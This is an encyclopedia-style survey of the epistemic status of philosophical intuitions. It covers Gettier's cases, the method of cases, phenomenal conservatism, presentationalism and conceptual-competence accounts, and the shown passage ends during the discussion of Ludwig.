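# The epistemic status of intuitive judgments

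## What intuitive judgments are and what has been claimed for them

In philosophy, an intuition is a mental state or event in which a proposition strikes someone as true without conscious reasoning. For example, it strikes most people at once that a square could not have five sides and that torturing a creature for fun is wrong. An intuitive judgment is a judgment someone makes because of an intuition, though some philosophers think the two are the same thing. The everyday word "intuition" also covers hunches, such as a parent's feeling that a child is innocent or a fire officer's sudden sense of where a fire will go next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) leaves hunches aside, on the assumption (which not everyone shares) that the intuitions philosophers care about form a distinct psychological kind.

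Philosophers care about intuitive judgments because philosophical theories often seem to succeed or fail by how well they fit these judgments, roughly as theories in physics do with observations. Instruments and repeatable experiments support observation, but it is much less clear what supports intuitive judgments. Several philosophers have claimed a special status for them.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

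The standard example comes from Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Philosophers in the 1950s often defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they have good enough grounds for believing it. Gettier argued that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know.

He first asked his readers to grant two points. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The other is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, deduces a second from it, and accepts the second as a result, then that person is justified in believing the second.

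Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he correctly deduces that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is therefore true, he believes it, and by the second point he is justified in believing it.

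Gettier took it to be clear that Smith does not know that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket, and nearly all his readers agreed. If knowledge were justified true belief, Smith would know this, so knowledge is not justified true belief. The argument rests mainly on a judgment about one imaginary job applicant. It shows that justification, truth and belief are not enough for knowledge, though knowledge may still require all three.

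Gettier's paper does not contain the word "intuition." Along with his verdict, Gettier noted that the deduced statement is true because of the coins in Smith's pocket, while Smith doesn't know how many coins are there and relies on a count of the coins in another man's pocket. Readers can take this remark as an argument that justifies the verdict, or as an explanation of a verdict they have already accepted immediately. Much of the later dispute about intuitions concerns which reading is right.

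### The method of cases

Philosophers call this procedure the method of cases: they test a general theory against judgments about particular, often imagined, cases. It is much older than 1963. In *Epistemic Intuitions* (2007), Jennifer Nagel traces it to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is simply true belief. Socrates replies with the case of a lawyer who has an innocent client but little evidence or time, and so wins the jury over with rhetoric. The jurors' belief that the man is innocent is true, but Theaetetus readily grants that they do not know it. Nagel points out that he cannot have reached this verdict by applying his own definition, since the verdict contradicts it. This is why such judgments look like an independent check on theory. Epistemologists disagree about whether they are as good a check as observation.

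Moral philosophers use the method constantly. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asked readers to imagine a superb transplant surgeon with five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man of the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he says no, with regrets. May the surgeon cut him up anyway and save the five? Everyone Thomson had asked said that the surgeon may not. (That is a report of conversations, not a survey.)

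The verdict counts against act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if and only if it maximizes well-being, because operating would kill one person and save five. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the surgeon acts in secret and the outcome is certain, which blocks the reply that the killing would do more harm in the long run by scaring people away from hospitals.

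Everyone also agreed that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. Philippa Foot, who devised the trolley case, had explained the difference by saying that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The surgeon would kill one rather than let five die, whereas the driver kills somebody either way. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five die, yet it seemed to Thomson that the bystander may turn the trolley. If that is right, Foot's principle is false. Each case in the series narrows the range of principles that could be true.

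When a theory conflicts with an intuitive judgment about a case, the conflict alone does not show which to give up. Nagel describes two policies. In reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman proposed, the theorist revises both the general theory and the judgments about cases until they agree. In what Rudolf Carnap called explication, the theorist uses the judgments only as a starting point for framing an exact concept, which the theorist then assesses by its usefulness in science. Carnap's example was temperature. A room feels warmer to someone coming in from a snowstorm than to someone coming out of a sauna, and both learn to trust the thermometer.

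Intuitions can also be about general propositions. The second point that Gettier asked readers to grant, that justification carries over from premises to what a person deduces from them, is a general claim that readers accept because it seems right. Another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the principle that a heap of sand remains a heap when it loses one grain, which also seems obvious. But applying it repeatedly would force us to call a single grain a heap, so at least one thing that seems obvious about heaps must be false.

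### Justification, defeat, inference and the a priori

A woman who looks up at a station clock showing twenty past three has justification for believing that it is twenty past three. Justification here means a good reason to think the belief true, rather than a reason why holding it would be pleasant or useful. She has this justification even if the clock is slow, which is the first of the two points in the Gettier argument.

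Her justification is prima facie, meaning that it stands unless something defeats it. If her phone and her watch both show four o'clock, she has a defeater that counts against the belief itself. If a porter mentions that the clock stopped last week, it may still be twenty past three, but she can no longer rely on the clock. Critics of intuition mostly offer defeaters of this second kind, which discredit the source of a belief. They try to show that people's reactions to stories like Smith's are an unreliable guide, and rarely that Smith does know about the coins.

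Some justification depends on inference. If a woman infers from the newspapers piled up at her neighbours' door that they are away, her justification depends on her being justified in believing other things, about the newspapers and about what people do when they are at home. If she believes that she has a headache, her justification is non-inferential, meaning that it does not depend on her being justified in believing other propositions from which she infers it. Her belief is still grounded in the headache, which is not itself a belief.

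A belief has a priori justification when its justification is independent of sense experience. To find out whether Anna is taller than Ben, we have to look at them or ask somebody. But we can know without looking that if Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carla, then Anna is taller than Carla. We need experience to learn the word "taller", but we don't need experience of Anna, Ben and Carla to justify the conditional. A priori justification is easily confused with non-inferential justification, but they are different. A mathematician who works through a long proof has a priori justification that is inferential. A woman's belief that she has a headache is non-inferential but not a priori, since nobody else could know it by reflection alone.

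### The state and what it is about

"The intuition that Smith does not know" can mean either the mental state of a reader to whom it seems that Smith does not know, or the proposition that Smith does not know, which is true or false whatever anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the intuiting and the intuited, and philosophers who say that intuitions are evidence may mean either.

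It matters whether the evidence is the mental state or only the proposition. If it is the mental state, philosophers who study knowledge start from facts about people's minds, and they must explain why those facts reveal anything about knowledge. They would also be arguing in a way they seldom do on paper. Gettier's premise, for example, is about Smith, not about how Smith's situation strikes people. If the evidence is only the proposition, that difficulty disappears, but it is hard to see what entitles anyone to accept the premise, and the fact that it seems true looks relevant to that.

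The usual solution gives both the seeming and the proposition a role. When it seems to a reader that Smith does not know, this gives the reader prima facie, non-inferential justification for believing that Smith does not know, and the reader can then use that proposition as a premise against the theory. This position is coherent and probably the best version of the view that intuitions are evidence, but it depends entirely on the first step, the claim that its seeming so justifies the reader in believing it.

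### The claims about special status

Philosophers who think that intuitive judgments differ in kind from other judgments have pointed to several features.

The boldest claim made for intuitive judgments is that they have bedrock status, meaning that they justify other beliefs and need no justification themselves. Herman Cappelen calls this feature "Rock" in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* and argues that philosophers' judgments about cases do not have it.

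According to Feltz and Bishop's *The Proper Role of Intuitions in Epistemology*, most philosophers who write about intuitions claim that intuitions are non-inferential. Hilary Kornblith is among those who disagree. He holds that background beliefs shape people's intuitive judgments in ways they cannot detect through introspection.

An intuitive judgment can be recalcitrant in two ways. It may persist despite evidence against it, as when the heap principle still seems true to people who have worked out that it cannot be. It may also persist when the arguments given for it fail. Someone who defends the verdict on the surgeon with an argument and then realizes the argument is bad will usually still think that the surgeon must not operate.

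Others trace intuitive judgments to conceptual competence, the mastery of a concept needed to understand propositions containing it. On this view, a person who grasps the concept of knowledge and understands the story about Smith needs nothing further to judge the case correctly.

A final claim is that intuitions have a distinctive feel. Berit Brogaard, as Preston reports in *Intuition in Analytic Philosophy* (2015), describes an attraction to a proposition so intense that one can hardly imagine other people not sharing it. This feel would not itself give a judgment any authority, but it matters because people could use it to recognise the states that have authority. Some philosophers report that they find no such feel in themselves.

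Writers often make these claims together, and sometimes argue for one by giving evidence for another, but the claims are logically independent. A man who mistakes a stranger across the street for a friend forms his belief without inferring it from anything, yet drops it as soon as the stranger turns round, so a non-inferential judgment can be easy to give up. A gambler who has watched black come up ten times may be unable to shake the conviction that red is due, even though he has no justification for it. *Déjà vu* has a distinctive feel but does not depend on mastery of concepts. The judgment that all bachelors are unmarried depends entirely on that mastery, and for many people it has no particular feel.

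A judgment can also have one form of recalcitrance without the other. Someone may be sure that a shop shuts at six and give as their reason that all the shops in town do. On learning that this is false, they may remain sure, because the generalisation was never why they thought so. Yet they change their mind at once when they read a different closing time on the shop's door.

The difference between bedrock status and non-inferential justification is easier to miss. Suppose a reader believes that Smith does not know, and the belief is justified because it seems to the reader that he doesn't. The belief is then non-inferential, but it still needs justification, which the seeming provides, just as the headache justifies the belief about the headache. Bedrock status in the full sense means that the judgment needs no support of any kind, from beliefs or anything else. Many defenders of intuition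 do not claim this, so an argument against it may not affect their view.

Which claims about intuitions a philosopher finds plausible depends partly on what they think an intuition is. Some hold that it is a belief, or a belief with a certain kind of origin; David Lewis wrote that intuitions "are simply opinions". Others hold that it is a disposition or inclination to believe, which someone can have without believing. A third group holds that it is a conscious state distinct from both, in which a proposition seems true or is presented to the mind as true.

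### How "intuition" became the philosophers' word

The word "intuition" comes from the Latin *intueri*, to look at. According to Preston, medieval philosophers used it and related words for the mind's direct grasp of something outside itself. In that sense an intuition could not be mistaken, just as nobody can see a cat that isn't there. John Locke, writing in the late seventeenth century, also thought intuition was certain, but he applied it to how the mind's own ideas agree or disagree. He held that the mind perceives "by bare intuition", without the help of any other idea, that white is not black, that a circle is not a triangle, and that three is more than two. He thought no human knowledge was more certain. The contemporary notion is much weaker, since an intuition now gives only justification that other considerations can defeat.

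The image of bedrock comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he considers what justifies a person in following a rule one way rather than another. He argues that the justifications eventually run out. The person then reaches bedrock, their spade can dig no further, and all they can say is that this is simply what they do. Wittgenstein's bedrock is therefore a way of acting rather than an insight that something is true, so it fits poorly with the idea that intuitions are evidence.

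The best-known statement of that idea is in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures that Saul Kripke gave at Princeton in January 1970. Some philosophers had argued that it makes no sense to ask whether Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election unless one adds a description. Described as "Nixon" he might have lost, but described as "the winner" he could not have. Kripke imagined one man pointing at Nixon and saying that he might have lost, and another correcting him in this way, and asked which of the two was the philosopher with an unintuitive theory. He said that he took something's having intuitive content to be "very heavy evidence" in its favour, and doubted that anything could be more conclusive. The remark was about the notion of a property that a thing has only by accident, not about a verdict on a case like Smith's, but later writers have tended to quote it as though it covered both.

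The date fits Cappelen's view of Centrality, his name for the thesis that contemporary analytic philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence. He thinks the thesis is false and that philosophers began describing themselves this way only recently. In a footnote, he says that the leading writers on philosophical method before roughly 1970, among them Wittgenstein, Carnap, Quine and Davidson, would have been very surprised to hear it said of their own work, but he does not document this there. The *Theaetetus* does not refute his claim that the description is recent, because people can test theories against cases for two thousand years without describing what they do as relying on intuitions.

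Why the description caught on is uncertain. The logician Jaakko Hintikka suggested in 1999, in a passage that *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds* discusses, that philosophers were copying Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which uses speakers' sense of what is grammatical as data. But Andow (2015) found in *How "Intuition" Exploded* that the word "intuition" spread across many academic disciplines over the same decades, so its spread is poor evidence that philosophers in particular had changed their methods.

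## Intuitions as conscious presentations that justify belief

Kripke called intuitive content very heavy evidence, but he said little about why it should be evidence. One explanation compares intuition to perception. Someone who sees a red apple on a table has good reason to believe that the apple is there, without first having to prove that their eyes work. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have argued that an intuition is a conscious experience of the same general kind as seeing the apple. Most of them think it gives the same kind of reason for belief, but they disagree about which feature of the experience supplies that reason.

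### Bealer's seemings

George Bealer gave the description that later writers have either adopted or tried to improve. Bealer (1998), in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, wrote, "When you have an intuition that A, it seems to you that A." "Seems" here refers to a kind of conscious episode. It does not express doubt, as it does when people say that it seems to be raining because they are not sure. For example, one of De Morgan's laws in logic is that if P and Q are not both true, then at least one of them is false. To a student who first meets the law in symbols, it often seems neither true nor false. After a moment's thought it just seems true, and that conscious episode is the intuition.

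Bealer believed many mathematical theorems because he had seen the proofs, though they did not seem to him either true or false. He remembered that 25 squared is 625, but he had no intuition about it. Hunches also differ from intuitions. Someone guessing which of two closed fists holds a coin may have a hunch that it is the left, but it does not seem to them that the coin is there, and the hunch vanishes when the right fist opens to show the coin. An intuition, like an optical illusion, can persist after someone discovers that it is false.

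Bealer also thought that the intuitions philosophers need, which he called rational intuitions, present their content as necessary. For example, it seems to us that if P is true, then it must be false that P is not true. We also expect a house to fall when someone digs away the ground beneath it, but it does not seem that the house must fall, since we can imagine it staying where it is.

In Bealer's view, none of this explains why intuitions are evidence. He argued that only a connection with truth could explain that, and that this connection comes from what it takes to possess a concept. Other philosophers have adopted his description and added that a seeming can justify a belief simply by being the kind of experience it is.

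### Huemer's phenomenal conservatism

Michael Huemer makes the most general form of this claim, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. In *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), he proposed that if it seems to someone as if P, that person thereby has at least prima facie justification for believing that P. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) revised the principle to say that if it seems to someone that P, then, in the absence of defeaters, that person thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that P.

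The 2007 principle says "some degree" because a weak and wavering appearance should not give full justification. Huemer also meant it to cover every kind of justification, whereas the 2001 principle covered only non-inferential justification. The most important word in both versions is "thereby". It means that the seeming itself supplies the justification, so the person doesn't also need evidence that seemings are usually right.

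Huemer treats sensory experience, apparent memory, introspection and intuition as kinds of a single state, which he calls an appearance. His examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* are a squirrel outside the window, the memory of eating a tomatillo cake, a slight thirst, and the proposition that nothing can be completely blue and red at the same time.

An appearance should not be counted as a belief, because the principle would then allow beliefs to justify themselves. Richard Foley showed why that would be absurd. Suppose a woman has nearly enough evidence to justify a belief, and she forms the belief anyway. If believing something gave her a little justification for it, forming the belief would supply the justification she lacked. But if she has nearly enough evidence and the proposition then comes to *seem* true to her, it is not odd to think that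 she now has enough.

### Chudnoff: seeming to see what makes it true

For Elijah Chudnoff, an intuition involves more than a claim seeming true. *The Problem of Intuitive Presence* (Egler, 2022) discusses one of his examples, the claim that two circles can have at most two common points. Most readers who think about this claim will picture two circles crossing, and the picture prompts an intuition that the claim is true. According to Chudnoff, the claim then seems true to the reader, and at the same time the reader seems to be aware of what makes it true, namely how the two curves have to part once they have crossed twice.

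Seeing an apple on a table has the same two parts. It seems to the viewer that there is an apple there, and the viewer also seems to be aware of the apple, whose presence makes this true. Chudnoff holds that perceptual experiences and intuitions both justify beliefs because they have these two parts.

He contrasts the circles with the theorem that, in a four-sided figure whose corners all lie on a circle, the products of the two pairs of opposite sides add up to the product of the diagonals. A reader who works through a proof will have a justified belief in the theorem, but most people will have no intuition of it, because they can't see that it is true just by thinking about it.

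Chudnoff's condition is stricter than Huemer's. Suppose a man looks at his neighbour's closed garage and it seems to him that the car is inside, though he does not seem to himself to be aware of the car. On Huemer's principle, the seeming by itself gives him some justification. On Chudnoff's account, any justification he has must come from elsewhere, such as what he knows of his neighbour's habits.

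Egler grants for the sake of argument that intuitions have a character like this, but finds it puzzling that the intuition is about *every* pair of circles when the reader pictured only one. Egler compares this with a well-known puzzle about sight, that we seem to see a whole apple although light reaches us only from its front. The comparison doesn't seriously threaten Chudnoff's view, since nobody concludes from the puzzle about sight that we have no reason to believe in whole apples. But it does suggest that something besides the picture helps to produce the intuition. If that were an inference from background beliefs, intuition would be less like perception than it seems.

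### Bengson: presentations

In *The Intellectual Given*, Bengson (2015) complains that Bealer did not explain what a seeming is, and tries to say what kind of mental state it is. He divides mental states with content into three kinds.

A hope that it will rain has a content but, unlike a belief that it will rain, does not represent the world as one in which it will rain. A perceptual experience goes further than a belief and *presents* the world as being a certain way, so the person has the impression that it is that way.

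Someone who has memorised that the square root of 2209 is 47 believes it without having a conscious impression that it is true. In Bengson's retelling of an anecdote, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan hails a taxi numbered 1729 and immediately sees that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1 + 1728 and 729 + 1000). Bengson believes this too, but only Ramanujan had the intuition.

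Bengson describes the features of presentations without strictly defining them. We form beliefs on the basis of other mental states, but we simply have presentations. They can be clear or hazy. Unlike guesses and judgments, they are involuntary. A reader can decide to think about Smith and his ten coins, but cannot decide how the case will strike them. Presentations dispose us to believe what they present and make believing it seem reasonable to us.

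Hunches and guesses are not presentations, because we can guess that the coin is in the left fist without having any impression that it is there. Inclinations to believe take more work to separate, since an intuition normally brings one with it. Bengson imagines a Dr Jones who has a theory about the disappearance of the Rocky Mountain locust and reads an article containing decisive evidence against it. The theory no longer strikes Jones as true, yet he still feels drawn to it because, without realising it, he badly wants it to be right. Jones has an inclination to believe and no intuition. (Bengson thinks the reverse is possible too.)

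People also cannot always put into words what is presented to them. An ordinary thinker and a logician may both grasp one of De Morgan's laws, although the ordinary thinker can say only that an "or" statement being false is somehow tightly connected to its parts being false. When the logician states the law, the ordinary thinker may say that this is what they saw. If Bengson is right about this, asking people what seems true to them is an imperfect way to find out what their intuitions are.

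### Why a presentation might justify a belief

Bengson argues from the perspective of the person who has the experience. When a woman has the impression that there is an apple on the table, her position is not neutral between believing that there is one and believing that there isn't. If she has no reason to distrust her eyes, it would be unreasonable to fault her as a believer for thinking that there is an apple, but she would be at fault for thinking that there is none.

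This reasoning does not depend on colours and shapes, so Bengson thinks it applies equally to a woman who has the impression that Smith does not know. He concludes that people who lack reason to question a presentation have at least some prima facie justification for believing what it presents, a view he calls presentationalism.

The same features are supposed to explain why the presentation needs no justification itself. We can ask what justifies a belief because people form beliefs on grounds, which may be good or bad. But nobody forms the experience of seeing an apple on grounds, so there are none to assess.

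Some presentations do appear to depend on others. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" may have the impression that the tank is empty, but it will seem to her to come by way of the gauge. Likewise, a philosopher who has followed a long argument may find that its conclusion now strikes her as true, but by way of the premises. Bengson does not count her impression as an intuition, because he reserves the word for intellectual presentations that do not seem to come by way of any other. He calls such presentations translucent.

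On this view, the intuition needs no justification, but the judgment depends on the intuition for support and so is not bedrock in the full sense. Wilfrid Sellars dismissed the idea of a "given" that supports beliefs in this way as a myth, but Bengson thinks this modest form of the given is not a myth.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ole Koksvik instead takes intuitions to be conscious states that push a person to believe a proposition. Dr Jones looks like a problem for the view that this push justifies belief, because he feels it too. Bengson uses the case against the similar idea that experiences justify beliefs because we can't resist them. He compares that idea to saying that a kleptomaniac is justified in stealing because she is compelled to steal.

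A defender of Koksvik can reply that an intuition pushes us towards its own content, whereas Jones's wish pushes him towards a theory that no longer seems true to him. The reply is fair, but it implies that the push matters only when it comes from an experience that puts something forward as true, which is very close to what Bengson means by a presentation.

### The parity argument

These philosophers differ over details, but they all rely on, or could accept, an argument of the following form:

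1. Perceptual experience gives people prima facie justification for believing what they seem to perceive.
2. It does so because it has a certain feature, and any state with that feature would do the same.
3. Intuitions have that feature.
4. Therefore, intuitions give people prima facie justification for believing what they intuit.

The argument is valid, and most philosophers other than sceptics would accept the first premise in some form. James Pryor defended a strong form, quoted in Chudnoff's review of *Seemings and Justification*, on which the experience by itself is enough to justify the belief immediately. The hard part is finding a single feature that makes both the second and third premises true. Huemer says the feature is that something seems to be so, Chudnoff says it is seeming awareness of what makes it so, and Bengson says it is being a presentation.

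Critics can propose features that perception has and intuition lacks, such as sensation. Bengson responds by pointing to our sense of where our limbs are. A man with his hand behind his back can tell that his thumb is above his forefinger, often with no distinctive sensation, and he is surely justified in believing it.

A better candidate is contact with the facts. The apple helps to cause the man's experience of it, but the impossibility of a five-sided square does not seem to cause anything. Huemer replies with an argument that Richard Fumerton used for a different purpose. A sufficiently vivid hallucination of an apple justifies the belief that there is an apple just as seeing one does. The hallucination involves no contact with an apple, so contact cannot be what justifies the belief when there really is an apple.

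This persuades only people who agree that the hallucinating person is justified. Reliabilists, who think a belief is justified if and only if a reliable method produced it, may not agree, and the parity argument is most vulnerable to their objection. If they are right that perception justifies because it is reliable, the third premise means that intuitions are reliable too, and no description of what it is like to have an intuition could show that.

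A related worry is how anyone's mind could be in touch with numbers and moral values if they exist outside space and time. Bengson replies that this is a problem for everyone who believes in such things, whether or not they believe in intuition, and that people who think numbers are ideas in the mind do not face it. He also points out that his thesis is about justification, but most philosophers want knowledge as well. A hallucination may justify a belief that there is an apple on the table, but it cannot give anyone knowledge of an apple. If intuitions were like hallucinations, we could be justified in believing that Smith does not know about the coins without knowing it ourselves.

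Some philosophers reject parity between intuition and perception in favor of intuition. Laurence BonJour, for example, trusts intuition and introspection but denies that sensory experience directly justifies beliefs about the world. He says that intuitions justify beliefs only after careful thought, that they present their contents as necessary, and that further reflection can in principle correct them.

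Huemer replies that we could equally well require people to look carefully. He adds that if the fact that something seems necessary is a reason to believe it is necessary, it is hard to see why the fact that something seems true should not be a reason to believe it is true. As for correction, mathematicians once found it obvious that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. They gave this up because it led to contradictions, and reflecting on the original intuition would not have revealed the mistake.

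Moffett (2025), in *The Indispensability of Intuitions*, extends the case well beyond logic, mathematics and philosophy, the fields from which defenders of intuition usually argue. Like Bealer, he treats intuitions as a distinct kind of state that we cannot reduce to more familiar ones. But he thinks that they are a ubiquitous part of mental life, that their status as evidence is no more puzzling than that of any other source, and that people who give them up undermine their knowledge on a very broad scale. (Bealer, by contrast, thought that rational intuition was silent about falling houses and the danger of electrical sockets.)

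If Moffett is right, critics cannot reject intuitions as evidence and still keep the rest of what they know. But this kind of argument works only against rejecting all intuitions. We depend on our eyes, yet we distrust them in fog. Similarly, someone who accepts that intuitions are indispensable in daily life might reasonably doubt them when they concern rare and complicated imaginary cases.

### Do the rival theories defeat themselves?

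Huemer also argues that anyone who rejects phenomenal conservatism ends up with no justified beliefs, including the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false. The argument depends on the difference between having a justification for a belief and holding the belief *because of* that justification. Huemer's example is Henry, who understands compelling arguments for the theory of evolution but is too stubborn to accept them. When his tarot card reader tells him that the theory is true, he believes her. Henry has good reasons for his belief, but it is unjustified because he holds it on the tarot reader's word.

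The argument then runs as follows:

1. Leaving aside cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith, we believe things because of how they appear to us.
2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification.
3. So if appearances are not a source of justification, none of these beliefs is justified.
4. One of these beliefs is the critic's belief that appearances are not a source of justification.

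Huemer says this directly shows that nobody could be justified in denying phenomenal conservatism, not that the view is true. He thinks its truth follows if we also assume only that *something* is justified to some extent, which is the least anyone in an argument can assume.

A reliabilist might answer that their belief in reliabilism is justified because a reliable method produced it. Huemer replies that the method's reliability is not why they hold the belief. A brain in a vat with all the same appearances would believe the same things, though its methods would be unreliable. The reliabilist could instead say that appearances do justify beliefs, because they are usually correct. Huemer accepts that this version is not self-defeating. But it implies that intuitions justify beliefs only if they are usually correct, which many critics doubt.

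The bigger problem is that the argument seems to prove less than Huemer needs. *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010), a blog post that sets it out in numbered premises, concludes that there can be justified beliefs only if appearances are *sometimes* a source of justification. Phenomenal conservatism is the stronger view that they always are, unless something defeats them. BonJour can therefore accept the conclusion and hold that only some appearances justify beliefs.

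Huemer replies that the line between good and bad appearances must not be arbitrary, and that the difference must help to explain why we hold our beliefs. BonJour thinks the proposition that 1 + 2 = 3 is justified because it seems necessary, but people believe it simply because it seems true, and someone with no concept of necessity would believe it too. Huemer says that on BonJour's view they would all be like Henry.

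Peter Markie's answer to the second reply is convincing. Striking a match causes it to light, while the oxygen it needs is a background condition. In the same way, an appearance might justify a belief only under certain conditions, for example when it comes from a mind that is working properly. The believer need not have been moved by those conditions, since the belief is still based on the appearance. Huemer has replied to Markie, but unless he can rule out background conditions altogether, the self-defeat argument does not establish his principle.

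Others object to the strategy itself. Moti Mizrahi (2014) argues that supporters of rival theories can construct similar self-defeat arguments, so Huemer's gives his own theory no advantage. Huemer replied that those arguments are unsound, but Mizrahi was not persuaded. Hasan argues in *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification* that the older view, on which justification rests on direct awareness of one's own mind, survives Huemer's argument. Bengson shares Huemer's conclusion about intuition but thinks the reasoning is of the wrong kind. Even if nearly all our beliefs rest on appearances, he argues, it doesn't follow that appearances justify them, just as the fact that most people act from self-interest doesn't show that self-interest justifies what they do.

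Another problem arises when appearances conflict. Huemer holds that defeaters must themselves rest on appearances. Suppose two lines look unequal but a ruler appears to show that they are equal. If each appearance counts against the other, something has to break the tie. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) concludes that neither appearances about appearances nor unjustified beliefs can break it. Only justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances could, and the strong form of the theory allows none.

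The argument is more successful against people who reject intuition altogether. Suppose a philosopher says that only sense experience can justify a belief. We can't see or hear that this is true, so the philosopher presumably accepts it because it seems right on reflection, which by the philosopher's own standard doesn't justify it. Bealer made a similar argument against empiricism, and BonJour called the rejection of all a priori reasons "intellectual suicide". These arguments don't protect any particular intuition, because a critic can consistently trust intuitions about simple logic and distrust intuitions about Smith.

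### Tainted sources

Markie's *The Mystery of Direct Perceptual Justification* (2005) contains the best-known example of a seeming with a disreputable cause. Two people panning for gold look at the same pebble, which is in fact a gold nugget. One has learned to recognise gold by sight, and this skill makes it seem to her that the pebble is gold. The other is a novice whose strong desire to find gold makes it seem so to him. If neither has any defeaters, phenomenal conservatism implies that both have some justification for believing that the pebble is gold. Markie thinks this cannot be right.

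In another of his examples, a man with a brain malfunction looks at a walnut tree and, for no reason, it seems to him that someone planted it on April 24, 1914.

Huemer's first reply is that any normal adult would have defeaters, since we all know that people cannot tell when a tree was planted by looking at it. We can stipulate that the man does not know this, but Huemer says the case is then so strange that we can hardly imagine it, and we should not trust our intuitions about it. This may be true, but it is awkward for a defender of intuitions to say, because many of the cases on which philosophers test their theories are strange too.

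Susanna Siegel's example is harder to dismiss because it is ordinary. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. This belief makes his face look angry to her, though it would look neutral to anyone else, and she is unaware of the effect. According to phenomenal conservatism, the look of Jack's face now gives her some justification for believing that he is angry, even though that same belief made his face look angry.

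The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies from defenders. Matthew Skene suggests that Jill is irrational but her belief is now rational for her to hold, and that we are confusing the two. Chris Tucker says that Jill has justification, but that she is to blame and lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to a woman who hallucinates a cat on the stairs without realising that a mushroom she ate caused it. The woman still has a reason to believe that a cat is there.

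The comparison with the hallucination is the most helpful of these, but it leaves out the troubling part of Jill's case, which is that she made a mistake in reasoning. She believed without evidence that Jack was angry, whereas eating a mushroom is not a mistake in reasoning. The most Huemer can say is that Jill cannot detect her mistake by looking at Jack, and that we should not expect her to ignore what she sees. That will satisfy someone who thinks justification depends only on how things are from the believer's point of view, but not someone who thinks a belief's history matters.

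Bengson's version of the view does no better here. He can explain why Dr Jones's wishful thinking gives him no justification, since it produces only a temptation to believe. But the novice's wish makes the pebble *look* like gold, which is a presentation. Chudnoff may be able to exclude the novice, who perhaps seems to be aware of a yellow pebble and not of anything that makes it gold, but he cannot so easily exclude Jill, who seems to see the anger in Jack's face.

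The pebble and the face are both examples of perception, so tainted sources do not show that intuition is worse than perception. They cast doubt on the second premise of the parity argument, because they suggest that whether an experience justifies a belief depends partly on where the experience came from. Tainted sources may still matter more for intuition in practice, because tainted perceptions are easier to correct. The novice can take his pebble to an assayer, and Jill can ask Jack whether he is angry. A philosopher who suspects that a favourite theory has affected how Smith's case strikes them can ask other people about Smith, but those answers will mostly be more intuitions.

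## Intuitions as the exercise of conceptual competence

If Jill's unfounded belief can make Jack's face look angry to her, then whether an experience justifies a belief may depend on the experience's origin as well as on what it is like. Many philosophers think intuitions have an especially good origin, because they come from understanding the concepts involved.

The view is meant to explain how we could be right about things that, unlike an apple on a table, have no effect on us, such as numbers and imaginary job applicants. Boghossian (2016), who rejects the view, explains its appeal in *Intuitions and the Understanding* by noting that if our judgments about such things come from our own concepts, we need access only to those concepts, and nobody finds that access mysterious.

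A concept here contributes to a thought roughly as a word's meaning contributes to a sentence. "Square" and the French "carré" express the same concept. Philosophers who trace intuitions to mastery of concepts disagree about what mastery involves, and so about how much it can justify.

### Ludwig: judgments from competence alone

*The Epistemology of Thought Experiments* (Ludwig 2007) gives the strictest version, using "intuition" for a conscious judgment that someone forms solely on the basis of competence with the concepts in it. This competence is a skill that doesn't require a theory. Most adults couldn't define "borrow", which they learned as children by using the word and being corrected, but they will say at once that a man who takes his neighbour's ladder and means to keep it hasn't borrowed it. Ludwig thinks thought experiments bring out this implicit knowledge, which is how people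 can learn something from the definition of a concept they already grasp.

The word "solely" in Ludwig's definition excludes judgments that rest on anything besides conceptual competence. A reader might say that Smith doesn't know about the coins because company presidents often change their minds, or because the reader took the question to be about what most people would say. Ludwig doesn't count these answers as intuitions, even if they are correct. He thinks that telling them apart from intuitions takes training. He also allows for answers other than yes and no, such as that the story leaves out something relevant or that the word in the question is too vague to settle the case.

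Ludwig holds that an intuition's origin justifies it. He compares intuition to memory. A man who remembers locking the door is entitled to believe that he locked it because his belief comes from what he knew at the time. A vivid image of the key in the lock may be a sign that he is remembering, but it doesn't entitle him to the belief, and he could have the image without having locked the door. Similarly, an intuition may have a characteristic feel, but that feel is at most a sign of its origin. Huemer and Bengson hold instead that the conscious state itself provides the justification.

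Competent judgments are reliable by definition on this account, so we need some reason to think that the judgments we take to be intuitions really are intuitions. Ludwig's reason is that nobody could possess a concept and be massively and systematically wrong in applying it. Someone who called every chair a table would not have our concept of a table. If most apparent intuitions are therefore genuine, we can find the ones that aren't by looking for those that conflict with the rest. This is a good argument about our use of a concept as a whole, but it is weaker when applied to philosophers' cases, because someone could be right about almost every ordinary instance of knowledge and still be wrong about Smith in Gettier's examples.

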